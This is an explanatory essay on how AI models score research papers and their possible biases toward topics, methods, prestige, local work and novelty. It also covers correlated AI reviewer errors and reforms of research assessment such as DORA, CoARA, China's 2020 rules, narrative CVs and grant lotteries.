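Earlier studies of tourism and library research found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to work with advanced statistics and lower scores to surveys. In Thelwall's word lists for health research, "regression" and "adjusted" were associated with higher scores in four of the 15 journals, but "statistically" and "significant" were associated with lower scores in five. "Qualitative", "semi-structured" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores in one journal and with lower scores in none. The models may therefore give lower scores to studies that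 use simple questionnaires and basic significance tests than to qualitative research in general.

### Bias or a real difference in quality?

None of these gaps proves bias by itself. Thelwall cites an analysis of 122,331 articles that found REF experts also gave lower scores to education and qualitative research. A model that copied the experts perfectly would show the same gap. Whether the experts were right is a separate and, Thelwall says, perhaps philosophical question.

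The problem is easier to see as two sums. For any two groups of papers, such as surveys and laboratory studies:

AI gap = real difference in quality + AI bias

expert gap = real difference in quality + expert bias

Subtracting the experts' score gap between two kinds of paper from the AI's gap removes the real difference in quality, which nobody can observe, and leaves the AI's bias minus the experts' bias. Suppose an AI evaluator scores surveys 0.4 points below laboratory studies, and experts scoring the same papers put the gap at 0.3. If the experts are fair, the AI is biased against surveys by 0.1 points. If the experts are biased against surveys by 0.2 points, the real difference is only 0.1 and the AI's bias is 0.3. Matched expert scores can therefore show that an AI evaluator is harsher than experts on one kind of paper, but not that either is fair.

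In clinical medicine, an earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with departments' average REF scores. Relative to those averages, ChatGPT favoured genetics and other theoretical biology over studies of patients. One possible reason is that the originality of laboratory papers is explicit, while a good clinical study may be cautious by design and valuable mainly because it is reliable and helps patients. Because the study used departmental averages, the size of the bias is uncertain.

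Without expert scores, researchers can still check for bias by comparing two models' scores, as in the test for self-preference. GPT-OSS gave relatively high scores to virus research, and Gemma gave relatively high scores to machine learning. Thelwall treats such differences as proof that at least one of the models is biased.

The proof needs one more check, because models may differ only in how widely they spread their scores. For example, one model might give virus papers 2.8 and surveys 2.2, while another gives them 2.7 and 2.5. The first scores virus papers higher and surveys lower than the second, but both put the topics in the same order. This could explain part of Thelwall's result, since GPT-OSS's journal averages were more spread out than Gemma's, but it can't explain all of it. Articles that mentioned "prevalence" tended to get low scores from Gemma, so a wider spread alone should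 have led GPT-OSS to score them lower, relative to other articles, than Gemma did. Instead, GPT-OSS scored them relatively higher.

The same reasoning applies when one model scores different versions of a paper. Gemma gave studies of patients relatively higher scores when given only the title and abstract than when given the full text. At least one of those inputs must produce biased scores, though the comparison can't show which. Neither comparison can reveal a bias that both models share, such as a possible bias against questionnaires.

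### Changing only the name

Researchers can test for prestige and gender bias more cleanly by giving an evaluator two copies of one paper that differ only in the author's name or institution. The copies are equal in quality, so any consistent gap between their scores is bias.

*Justice in Judgment* reports similar experiments in which AI reviewers also favoured elite institutions, but their judgments differed only slightly by gender. Kousha and Thelwall cite related work in which models' assessments of a text depended on the stated nationality or credibility of its source.

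An author's name can also sway human reviewers, sometimes strongly. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. An AI evaluator trained on reviews like these would probably favour the laureate too.

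Hiding authors' names is an obvious remedy, and it should work better for AI than for people, who often recognise a colleague's project. Kousha and Thelwall report that ChatGPT can rarely identify an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract. The full text gives more clues, and a model with web access might quickly find the authors.

Hiding authors' names doesn't guarantee equal treatment, however. Suppose surveys make up 60% of women's papers in a field but 40% of men's, and an evaluator marks surveys 0.3 points too low. Women's papers then lose an average of 0.06 points relative to men's. Swapping first names wouldn't reveal this bias, because the evaluator never used the names. An audit for gender bias therefore has to compare men's and women's average scores as well as scores for copies of the same paper under different names, though the averages may also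 differ because of real differences in quality.

Altered copies of a paper also can't show whether AI scores favour some topics. Changing "Leeds" to "Harvard" on a title page leaves the science alone, but a researcher can't turn a questionnaire study into a virus experiment of exactly the same quality. Changing the country where a survey took place falls between these two cases, because the country may affect how far the findings apply elsewhere.

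Blind panels are the best available benchmark for checking whether an AI evaluator favours some topics. Experts who don't know the authors score a set of papers, and the AI scores the same anonymous copies. Hiding the names keeps prestige out of the experts' scores, but experts can still mark down a method they dislike, since they can see that a paper is a survey, for example. Organisers could measure that dislike by having survey researchers and laboratory researchers each score both kinds of paper. If both groups rate the surveys lower, a real difference in quality becomes more plausible. If each group prefers its own kind of work, the panel's scores depend on who is on it, and an AI's agreement with them is weak evidence that the AI is fair.

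### Would normalising AI scores by field help?

Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each AI score by the average for its field and year, as with citation counts. This would remove the advantage of newer papers and of high-scoring fields such as neuroscience. Thelwall also thinks normalisation would probably help when comparing fields, though the differences between them are not yet well understood.

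The old dispute over whether to use the mean of ratios or the ratio of sums would hardly matter for AI scores. Suppose paper A scores 3.2 in a field where the AI's average score is 2.5, and paper B scores 3.0 in a field where the average is 3.0. The mean of ratios is 1.14 and the ratio of sums is 1.13. The two methods give different results for citations because average citation counts can differ eightfold between fields, whereas average AI scores all lie within a narrow range.

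Because AI scores fall in a narrow range, dividing them by the field average can also hide how exceptional a paper is within its field. If nearly all history papers score within 0.1 points of the field's average, a paper 0.2 points above it is exceptional, but the same lead is ordinary in a field where scores vary by half a point. Dividing by the average gives the two papers almost the same result. Ranking each paper within its own field avoids this, as Leiden's top-10% measure did for citations, and it suits AI scores better because only their order is informative.

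Both methods assume that every field is equally good on average. That assumption does not matter to a funder choosing among chemistry proposals, because it compares chemists only with other chemists. But normalised scores cannot help a government decide whether to move money from chemistry to history, because normalisation gives both fields the same average. If the AI's original scores reflected a real difference in quality between the fields, normalisation would remove it along with any bias.

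Normalising by broad field would also leave most of Thelwall's topic differences in place. If half the papers in a health field are laboratory studies averaging 2.7 and half are surveys averaging 2.3, dividing by the field average of 2.5 gives normalised scores of 1.08 and 0.92. The surveys still score lower, and the gap may attract less attention because calling the scores "normalised" implies that they have been corrected.

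An evaluator could normalise surveys separately, but this leads back to Waltman and van Eck's regress, in which each division can justify a finer one. Each finer division removes some bias and some real information, and nobody can tell how much of each without expert scores for comparison. Normalising by the author's country would be even riskier, since it would hide the effects of poor research funding as well as any bias in the model. A more cautious approach is to publish the scores with and without normalisation and have experts examine the groups whose positions change most.

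### Local research and work in other languages

A study of soil erosion in Mauritius may be very useful to Mauritian farmers but attract few citations, because few researchers elsewhere need it. Field normalisation doesn't fix this, because the study is still compared with soil research from around the world. Thelwall argues that AI evaluators have an advantage over citation counts here, because users can instruct them to give locally relevant work higher scores.

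In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) used ChatGPT 4o-mini to score 1,566 English-language articles with at least one author based in Mauritius, using each of three sets of instructions. The first set used the REF's usual definition of quality. The second kept originality and rigour but defined significance as significance for Mauritius. The third asked only about value to Mauritius and listed the country's main industries.

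The second set of instructions hardly changed the ranking, so adding a line about local relevance to a standard prompt may achieve very little. With the third set, scores for value to Mauritius had almost no correlation with the ordinary quality scores, and mostly weak negative correlations with citations. Social science had the highest average score, 2.59, compared with 1.86 for physical sciences and engineering.

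This shows that a prompt can change what an AI evaluator rewards. The accuracy of the new scores is unknown, as Nunkoo and Thelwall say, because no one had rated the articles' real value to Mauritius. Mentioning the country seems to matter a great deal. The 50 social science articles whose value scores were highest relative to their quality scores all named Mauritius in the title or abstract, and none of the bottom 50 did. This is reasonable up to a point, because local studies usually name the place they are about, but an author could also add the name to an abstract in a few seconds.

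Some articles scored well without naming the country. One described irrigation software for sugar cane, which its developers had tested in Mauritius. That looks like a sensible inference, though the prompt had listed sugar cane as an important industry. Another was about making cardboard from rice husks, and ChatGPT justified its high score by saying that rice growing is common in Mauritius. In fact the island imports nearly all its rice. Nunkoo and Thelwall count both articles among the cases in which ChatGPT correctly inferred local importance, which seems generous for the second. (The full article does discuss Mauritius's shortage of wood, so the high score may have been right for the wrong reason.)

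A local prompt also leaves a political decision to whoever writes it. Nunkoo and Thelwall drew their list of industries mainly from a central bank report and from Nunkoo's work on the national research strategy. Chemical theory and the classification of new species did poorly, although either might matter to the country later or help its universities train scientists. A government may reasonably prefer immediate benefits, but it should know that the prompt favours them.

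The REF's scale, which runs from nationally relevant to world leading, could also disadvantage local work. The guidance for arts and humanities panels explained that these words refer to quality, and that good work need not have an international topic or audience. A model given the scale without that explanation might mark down a county history because its subject is local.

Papers in languages other than English have been cited less, presumably because fewer people can read them. About 2% of the papers from universities in the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking were not in English. Waltman and colleagues excluded these papers by default because including them could disadvantage universities in countries such as France and Germany. This protected the universities' averages, but it gave researchers no credit for writing in their readers' language.

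A language model that reads German can score a German article directly, so AI could in principle do better. The evidence is thin, because the Mauritian study excluded articles in other languages and most of the other tests used English abstracts. Thelwall and Kurt noticed that in several fields, journals from countries where English isn't the main language were over-represented among the lowest-scoring ones. This may be because some of those journals published summaries for local readers, or because their English abstracts were often shorter and translated. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a model score the same article in its original language and in a careful English translation, since any consistent gap would be due to the language.

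## What happens when many decisions rest on similar evaluators?

Similar evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting several of them corrects fewer errors than consulting people who think differently. Shared metrics caused this problem before AI did. Many committees relied on the same journal rankings and short-term citation counts, so they undervalued the same kinds of research.

### Novel and interdisciplinary work under shared metrics

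Unusual research takes time to find readers. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measured the novelty of 661,643 articles from 2001 by the pairs of journals each one cited. A pair counted as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both journals, and it counted for more if the two had little in common. One highly novel paper explained how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 pairs they form were new.

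Only 11% of the papers had any new pairs, and the researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel. After 15 years, the highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than comparable papers with no new pairs. If 1% of the comparable papers reached that level, about 1.6% of the highly novel ones would. The highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%.

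The gains came slowly. Over periods shorter than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and a journal's impact factor counts only citations to articles from the previous two years. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower after adjustment for field and other differences, but without those adjustments, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors on average. Much of the eventual recognition came from other fields, and in their own field highly novel papers had no significant advantage even after 15 years.

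Journal rankings can also disadvantage interdisciplinary research. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, compared three British units that study innovation with three leading business schools, using publications from 2006 to 2010. One of their measures of diversity is the average distance between the disciplines of two papers picked at random from the same unit. The innovation units scored 0.73 to 0.81, and the business schools scored 0.60 to 0.72.

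British business schools use a list that sorts journals into five grades. One study found that the top journals on the list covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower ones, and that business schools outscored innovation units on it. Citations didn't support the business schools' higher scores. However, the study compared only six units, its citation averages had wide margins of error, and four of its five researchers worked at one of the innovation units. One earlier study found a weak penalty for interdisciplinary proposals in US grant reviews, and another found none among 185 Dutch physics programmes.

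If one business school undervalues innovation research, the people it turns down can apply elsewhere, unless every school uses the same journal list to judge candidates. Rafols and colleagues cite research suggesting that British economics departments, under pressure from national assessments, narrowed their hiring to mainstream economists.

### How alike are AI reviews?

Baumann and colleagues also used the 60 ICLR papers from their rewriting experiment to compare human reviews with reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They converted each review into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording and meaning. Two reviews with matching embeddings have a similarity of 1.

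| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |

The AI reviews also reused stock phrases. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no five-word phrase appeared in as many as 1% of a sample of the conference's own reviews.

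The table probably exaggerates the difference. Both models used the same prompt, which fixed the format of the review. The last row also compares one model's reviews with those of many different people, and a single human reviewer probably has favourite questions too. At the conference itself, where reviewers chose their own models and prompts, reviews that the EditLens detector labelled fully AI-generated were only slightly more similar across papers than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. Reviews with similar wording can also raise different objections.

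The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. An AI reviewer still agreed with a human about as well as another human did, since the correlation between two human reviewers was 0.14 for these papers and 0.18 for the whole conference. The agreement between the two models stands out, although with 60 papers the true correlation between them could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66.

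Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predicted the conference's decisions. They used 8,015 papers that had at least one review the detector classified as AI-generated and at least one that it did not. Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. The AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

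This test favours the human scores because area chairs based their decisions partly on them. Area chairs also saw the AI-generated reviews, but about four in five reviews were human, so the human average usually had more influence and less random error. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 against 0.751.

### Why more judges may not help

Suppose several judges score a paper and their errors are typically the same size. Let *n* be the number of judges and *r* the correlation between any two judges' errors. If one judge's error variance is 1, the error variance of their average score is:

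error variance of the average = *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

The second part shrinks as the panel grows. The first part stays, because it comes from errors that the judges share.

| Correlation between errors (*r*) | 4 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

If AI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.49, a hundred judges would be about as accurate as two independent ones. This is only an illustration, because 0.49 is the correlation between the models' scores, not their errors. Scores can be correlated even when there are no errors, since two perfect judges would always give the same score.

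The other correlations allow a rough correction. If the two models shared only what human reviewers also respond to, the correlation between their scores would be:

(GPT with human × Claude with human) ÷ human with human = (0.26 × 0.12) ÷ 0.14 = 0.22

The actual figure is more than twice that, so the models seem to share something that people don't. If it is error, their errors have a correlation of about 0.4, and the average of four AI judges has an error variance of 0.55. If it is real merit that human reviewers overlook, the models are better judges than their low agreement with people suggests. Sixty papers are too few to tell which it is, especially as Claude's correlation with the human scores was not statistically significant.

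### Is human disagreement worse?

Supporters of AI review can reply that human decisions are so erratic that some shared error would be worth accepting for more consistency. The two NeurIPS experiments measured this inconsistency by giving the same papers to two committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021).

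*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), while committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ordinary ICLR reviews to estimate the noise without duplicating any papers, and its simulation gave a similar rate of disagreement.

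Many of these disagreements were harmless. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. But the committees also disagreed about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. In some cases, one committee found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

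A single AI evaluator could remove most of this disagreement without improving the decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, and so agree perfectly but are still wrong. Cortes and Lawrence argue that, since any process makes errors, varied errors may be preferable because then no one type of paper always loses.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in scores was particular to the individual reviewer and half was shared by everyone who reviewed the paper. If the shared half reflected only the paper's merit, the average scores of two three-person committees would correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, so members of a committee probably shared some errors, perhaps because they discussed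 the paper. This implies a correlation of about 0.2 between human reviewers' errors, lower than the rough estimate for AI but well above zero.

Accuracy matters as well as independence. Suppose one AI judge has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for one human. The single AI is more accurate than the single human, but four humans together, with an error variance of 0.40, are slightly more accurate than four AIs, with 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If the single AI's error variance is 0.6 instead, the four AIs are more accurate, with 0.33.

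A mixed panel may be better still. If AI and human judges are equally accurate and AI errors are unrelated to human errors, a panel of two AIs and two humans has an error variance of about 0.33, compared with 0.40 for four humans and 0.55 for four AIs. The actual benefit depends on the second assumption, which may not hold because models learn from human writing.

### Losing the second opinion

Rejection by one conference is rarely the end of a paper. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS turned down in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared at other venues. One rejected paper has since had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among the accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations. (Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so the narrow range may hide a weak relationship.)

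Suppose a good but unusual paper has a 70% chance of rejection at each of five journals. If the journals decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 17%. If they all use one evaluator that gives the same verdict every time, that chance is 70%, and after one rejection the author gains nothing by submitting to another of them.

The same arithmetic can also benefit science. A badly flawed paper with the same 70% chance of rejection would get into at least one of five independent journals 83% of the time, but only 30% of the time if the journals shared an evaluator. Shared evaluators therefore do the most good where their verdicts are most reliable, as in checks for invented references, and the most harm where experts reasonably disagree, as they often do about importance.

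Authors may also make their papers more alike by revising them for the same evaluator. In Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment, the average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Part of that increase probably comes from the style of the rewriting models and would appear no matter who reviewed the papers.

### Do AI evaluators penalise novelty?

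There is little direct evidence. In the rewriting experiments, bolder claims of novelty could raise AI scores, but a paper that claims to be novel may not be.

We might expect AI evaluators to penalise novel work because people do. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. A model trained on human reviews could have learned to do the same. Automated quality checks could also count against immature ideas. An accuracy check would have favoured the old model of the solar system over Copernicus's Sun-centred one, which, as Hullman points out, was simpler but at first less accurate.

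However, the novel papers in the study by Wang and colleagues owed their success mainly to readers in other fields. A language model trained on the literature of every discipline might identify uses for a paper that specialists in its own field would miss. No one has shown that this happens, but it is a plausible advantage over a panel drawn from one department.

Researchers could test whether a model penalizes papers with unusual combinations of references by having it score them alongside ordinary papers from the same field. Papers from 2001 would be a poor choice, because the model may have learned from later literature which of them succeeded. Recent papers avoid this problem, but their value may take a decade to become clear. Expert scores would be available sooner, but the experts may share the bias the test is meant to detect.

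### The advantage of already cited work

Famous papers attract citations partly because they are famous, and AI may strengthen this effect. Andres Algaba and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024). They removed the references from recent machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 and other models to suggest replacements. The models favoured highly cited works more than the human authors had, and differences in publication year and venue didn't explain this.

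The experiment tested how models recommend papers, not how they score them. But reviewers often recommend papers too, when they point out work that authors failed to cite. Hullman found that some developers want AI reviewers to check for missing related work. A model that does this from memory will probably name well-known papers. Authors who want a better review will cite them, further raising those papers' citation counts.

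Human reviewers also press authors to cite particular papers, sometimes their own, but the papers vary from reviewer to reviewer. If one model wrote thousands of reviews, it could direct all those authors to the same few works. A search tool would help only if it ranked results by relevance, because one that put the most cited papers first would have the same bias.

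## What did the reforms of research assessment change?

Since the early 2010s, reformers have tried to reduce the influence of citation metrics on research careers. They have changed what many universities and funders say they value, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how committees decide or how researchers behave. China's reform was among the most forceful, and some universities soon found a way around part of it.

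### Declarations and promotion rules

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) came out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers. Its first recommendation is not to use journal metrics, such as the impact factor, to judge individual articles or scientists being considered for hiring, promotion or funding. More than 1,900 organisations and 15,000 individuals had signed it by May 2020, according to *Journal- or article-based citation measure?*, a study of promotions at a Swiss university. Signing is free, and DORA cannot punish signatories that don't change their practices.

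The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, published in July 2022, commits its signatories to recognise many kinds of contribution, to rely mainly on peer review, to stop using metrics such as the impact factor and h-index as proxies for quality, and to keep university rankings out of the assessment of researchers. Signatories also draw up action plans, and most of them belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA).

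Promotion rules are a better test of such promises than signatures. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) examined promotion and tenure documents from a representative sample of US and Canadian universities. The impact factor or a closely related term appeared in the documents of 40% of the research-intensive universities and 18% of those that mainly teach up to master's level. Of the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document and 13% expressed caution. None prohibited it, although DORA had been public for several years. The impact factor could have more influence than these figures suggest, since a committee can consider journal names without a written rule.

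Later studies cover different places, so they can't show a trend, but they don't suggest that institutions have stopped using metrics. Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, analysed more than 500 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies around the world. Academics in the Global South were twice as likely as those in the Global North to be promoted on the volume of their publications, according to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’* (2025). In Taiwan's medical schools, the impact factor still dominates promotion. *Faculty appointment and promotion in Taiwan’s medical schools, a systematic analysis* criticises this, but recommends replacing it with the h-index and related metrics. Farr (2025), in *The many dimensions of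 rethinking research assessment*, describes a survey by the publisher Springer Nature of more than 6,600 researchers, most of whom said their assessments were based entirely or mostly on metrics.

The figures on CoARA mostly describe who has joined. *CoARA by numbers* (Pölönen and Rushforth) reports that 450 European higher education institutions had signed by August 2025. They include 13% of all European higher education institutions, but 52% of those in the Leiden Ranking, which covers research-intensive universities. Signatories were also more likely than other institutions to have signed DORA. If they turn out to use metrics less than other universities, this may be because of the attitudes that led them to sign rather than the agreement itself.

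In June 2026 the European Commission published an independent study of 263 of the action plans, which SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on* summarises. Most plans dealt specifically with recognising diverse contributions, but only about one in six gave details on avoiding rankings. The biggest obstacle was dependence on other bodies, because many institutions were waiting for a national law, a funder's rules or a ministry's decision. ERA Portal Austria's *Study shows growing progress on research assessment reform across Europe* (2026) points out that the study contains no judgement of success or failure. A plan is also only evidence of an intention. SwissCore also mentions a survey by a CoARA working group, in which publication counts, grant income and citation metrics still carried the most weight.

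Researchers' beliefs about one another may explain some of the delay. DORA (2019) describes a survey of faculty at 55 US and Canadian institutions, in which respondents said that a journal's readership mattered most when they chose where to publish, but they thought their peers cared more about prestige. If that is typical, a department could keep pursuing famous journals even though few of its members want to. A declaration might help by making the private view public, if researchers expect committees to act on the declaration.

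The academic job market can limit the effect of one university's reform. Suppose a young researcher will apply for 20 posts, and five of the hiring committees have stopped looking at journal names. A paper in a famous journal still helps with the other 15 applications and does no harm with those five. The researcher's best strategy hardly changes until most employers reform, so a university that reforms early may see little change in how its own staff publish.

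### Rules in Britain and China

*The Metric Tide*, the 2015 British review, considered a proposal to save money by using metrics for more of the REF panels' work. It concluded that metrics should support expert judgement, not replace it, and set out principles for using them responsibly. The review mainly helped preserve the existing system of expert panels, which may not use journal impact factors. Universities are not bound by that rule and can still look at journal names when they choose what to submit or whom to hire.

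The REF also limits how many outputs a department can submit. A researcher's twentieth paper adds nothing to the result unless it is better than one the department would otherwise have entered. The limit avoids much of the reward for volume that Australia's old formula created, even if nobody changes their mind about metrics.

China attempted a much harder reform. In the 1990s, its administrators had begun assessing research by counting papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), partly to raise the country's international standing. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that many Chinese scholars also considered the counts fairer than peer review, which they thought personal connections and seniority distorted. So the metric was itself a reform, meant to reduce favouritism. SCI papers became a requirement for doctorates, jobs, promotions and grants. Universities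 also paid for them directly. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examined 168 policy documents from 100 universities and found rewards of $30 to $165,000 per paper.

The change followed a scandal early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists had infuriated the public by reporting human-to-human transmission of the virus in the New England Journal of Medicine before telling local health workers. In February 2020 two ministries ordered institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and to stop hiring or promoting people solely on their paper or citation counts. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that research-intensive universities had until 31 July to revise their policies, and that institutions that kept the incentives would lose some special funding. About a third of publications were to go to Chinese journals, according to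 Zhang and Sivertsen (2020). Money from the national science and technology programme could no longer pay for publishing in journals on a blacklist or warning list.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) predicted a significant fall in submissions from Chinese authors. Instead, they published 590,649 papers in indexed journals in 2020, a record at the time. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese publications in Scopus, a rival database, in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. (It calls this a 54% increase, but the counts imply 117%.)

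Rising output doesn't prove that the reform failed. Tang Li, a policy researcher at Fudan University, told Nature Index that the goal was to stop inappropriate publishing and citation practices, not to discourage SCI papers. Many of the papers that appeared in 2020 were already under way when the orders came, and nobody knows how many would have appeared without the orders. Citations to papers whose authors all worked in China also rose, from 15% below the world average for their field and year in 2018 to about 1% above it by 2025. The average alone can't show whether the research improved or Chinese authors cited one another more, as Italian authors did after 2011.

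Shu and colleagues found that 16 of China's 31 provincial science departments issued their own documents within a year, while the rest only forwarded the ministries' orders. None of the 16 proposed an alternative to the SCI. Some universities replaced the cash bonus with points for each SCI paper, and staff could convert the points into salary at the end of the year. The education ministry also kept promoting Double First-Class, a programme for elite universities that used citation-index data as a key criterion for admission. A university that took the reform seriously therefore risked its place in the programme.

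Misconduct has also persisted despite the ban on cash. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a survey published in 2024 in which 53.7% of medical residents at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of research misconduct. Without a matching survey from before 2020, it is unclear whether the ban reduced misconduct.

### Narrative CVs and the Dutch protocol

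Other reformers changed the CV. A conventional academic CV lists publications and grants, which makes them easy to count but leaves little room for anything else. In a narrative CV, applicants describe their contributions in prose. The Royal Society's template, published in 2019, has separate headings for contributions to knowledge, the development of other people, the research community and wider society. UK Research and Innovation later adopted a version for its own grant applications.

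Narrative CVs may help people whose best work was software, data or training others, but the evidence is still weak. CoARA's *The Commitments* lists narrative CVs among the approaches that organisations are piloting and should evaluate rigorously. In 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, noted that evidence that new assessment methods work was generally lacking.

Language models have also made the format easier to game, because an applicant can have a model rewrite a narrative until it sounds impressive, with almost no effort. As with the REF's environment statements, a panel may then mistake good writing for good work. The panel can check some of a narrative's claims, for instance by contacting former students or looking at how many people use a piece of software, but reviewers rarely have the time.

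The Dutch went further and changed the purpose of assessment. Under their Strategy Evaluation Protocol, a research unit writes a self-evaluation against its own aims, and a visiting committee discusses it with the staff in person. The results don't directly determine funding or a place in a ranking. An edition that took effect in 2015 dropped productivity as a separate criterion to reduce the pressure to publish more. The newest edition took effect in March 2026.

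All 13 Dutch research universities have signed the CoARA agreement, according to Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories*, so the Netherlands should be a good place to look for effects on behaviour. But Alex Rushforth, who has studied the Dutch reforms, said at the panel Farr describes that assessment problems are linked to career structures, leadership and competitive funding, and that reformers would have to address all of these at once. A Dutch researcher who wants a European grant or a job abroad still needs a CV that will impress people outside the Netherlands. The reforms have also met resistance at home. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, more than 170 Dutch academics signed a letter warning that the new approach would make assessment more arbitrary.

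### Drawing lots for grants

The rationale for partial lotteries is that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke tested this in 2011 with panel scores for 2,705 Australian health research proposals. They resampled the panel members' scores many times to see how much funding decisions depended on who was scoring. About 9% of the proposals won funding every time, 61% never did, and the other 29% won funding in some resamples but not others. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites similar evidence from the United States, where reviewers of the same health research applications showed little agreement.

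In the most common design, reviewers only decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from those. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that use it. The paper also explains that the funder may reject a proposal that every reviewer thought was the best while supporting one that barely passed. If 60 proposals pass and the funder can afford 20, for example, each has the same one in three chance. A more careful design funds the clear winners and draws lots only among proposals too close to separate, which is roughly what the Swiss National Science Foundation does.

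*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) sets out a theory of how a lottery could also save applicants' time. Applicants to a lottery compete only to enter the draw. If a grant is worth £100,000 to a researcher and one in four entrants wins, a place in the draw is worth £25,000 and justifies less work than the grant. If the funder doubles its budget and half the entrants win, a place is worth £50,000 and applicants work correspondingly harder for it. In the model, the benefits of funding and the work of applying rise together, so a bigger budget doesn't make a lottery more efficient.

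New Zealand's Health Research Council used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. In a 2020 survey of 126 applicants by Liu, Choy and colleagues, most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which isn't quite what the theory suggests. They may have been unsure where the threshold lay and written the best proposal they could. Still, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants, and 25% didn't.

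There is more evidence that lotteries change who wins. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) notes that the British Academy reported greater diversity among the people and institutions it funded after the first year of its trial. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study that associated a German scheme's move to a lottery before peer review with more women among those selected and lower estimated costs. The lower costs make sense because reviewers read only the proposals drawn in the lottery. The effect on diversity is less certain, because a lottery may change who applies as well as who is selected.

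Lotteries also reduce the benefit of gaming an AI evaluator, though their designers may not have had this in mind. When a funder ranks every proposal, an applicant who gains a few tenths of a point by rewriting for the evaluator can move from just below the funding line to a certain grant. When a funder draws at random from the proposals above a threshold, the same gain makes no difference to a proposal that would have passed anyway, and at most gives one that wouldn't have passed a chance of a grant.

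### Opening the data and removing journals

For decades, the main citation databases were commercial products, and people without a subscription couldn't check the figures used in decisions about researchers' careers. In 2017 the Initiative for Open Citations began persuading publishers to release their reference lists through Crossref, a non-profit that registers papers. In 2022 Crossref opened all the references it holds, and free databases such as OpenAlex now build on them. The OECD calls it paradoxical that organisations still often use closed data to monitor open science.

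Open data make manipulation easier to detect, but stopping it still requires someone to search the data and someone else to act on what they find.

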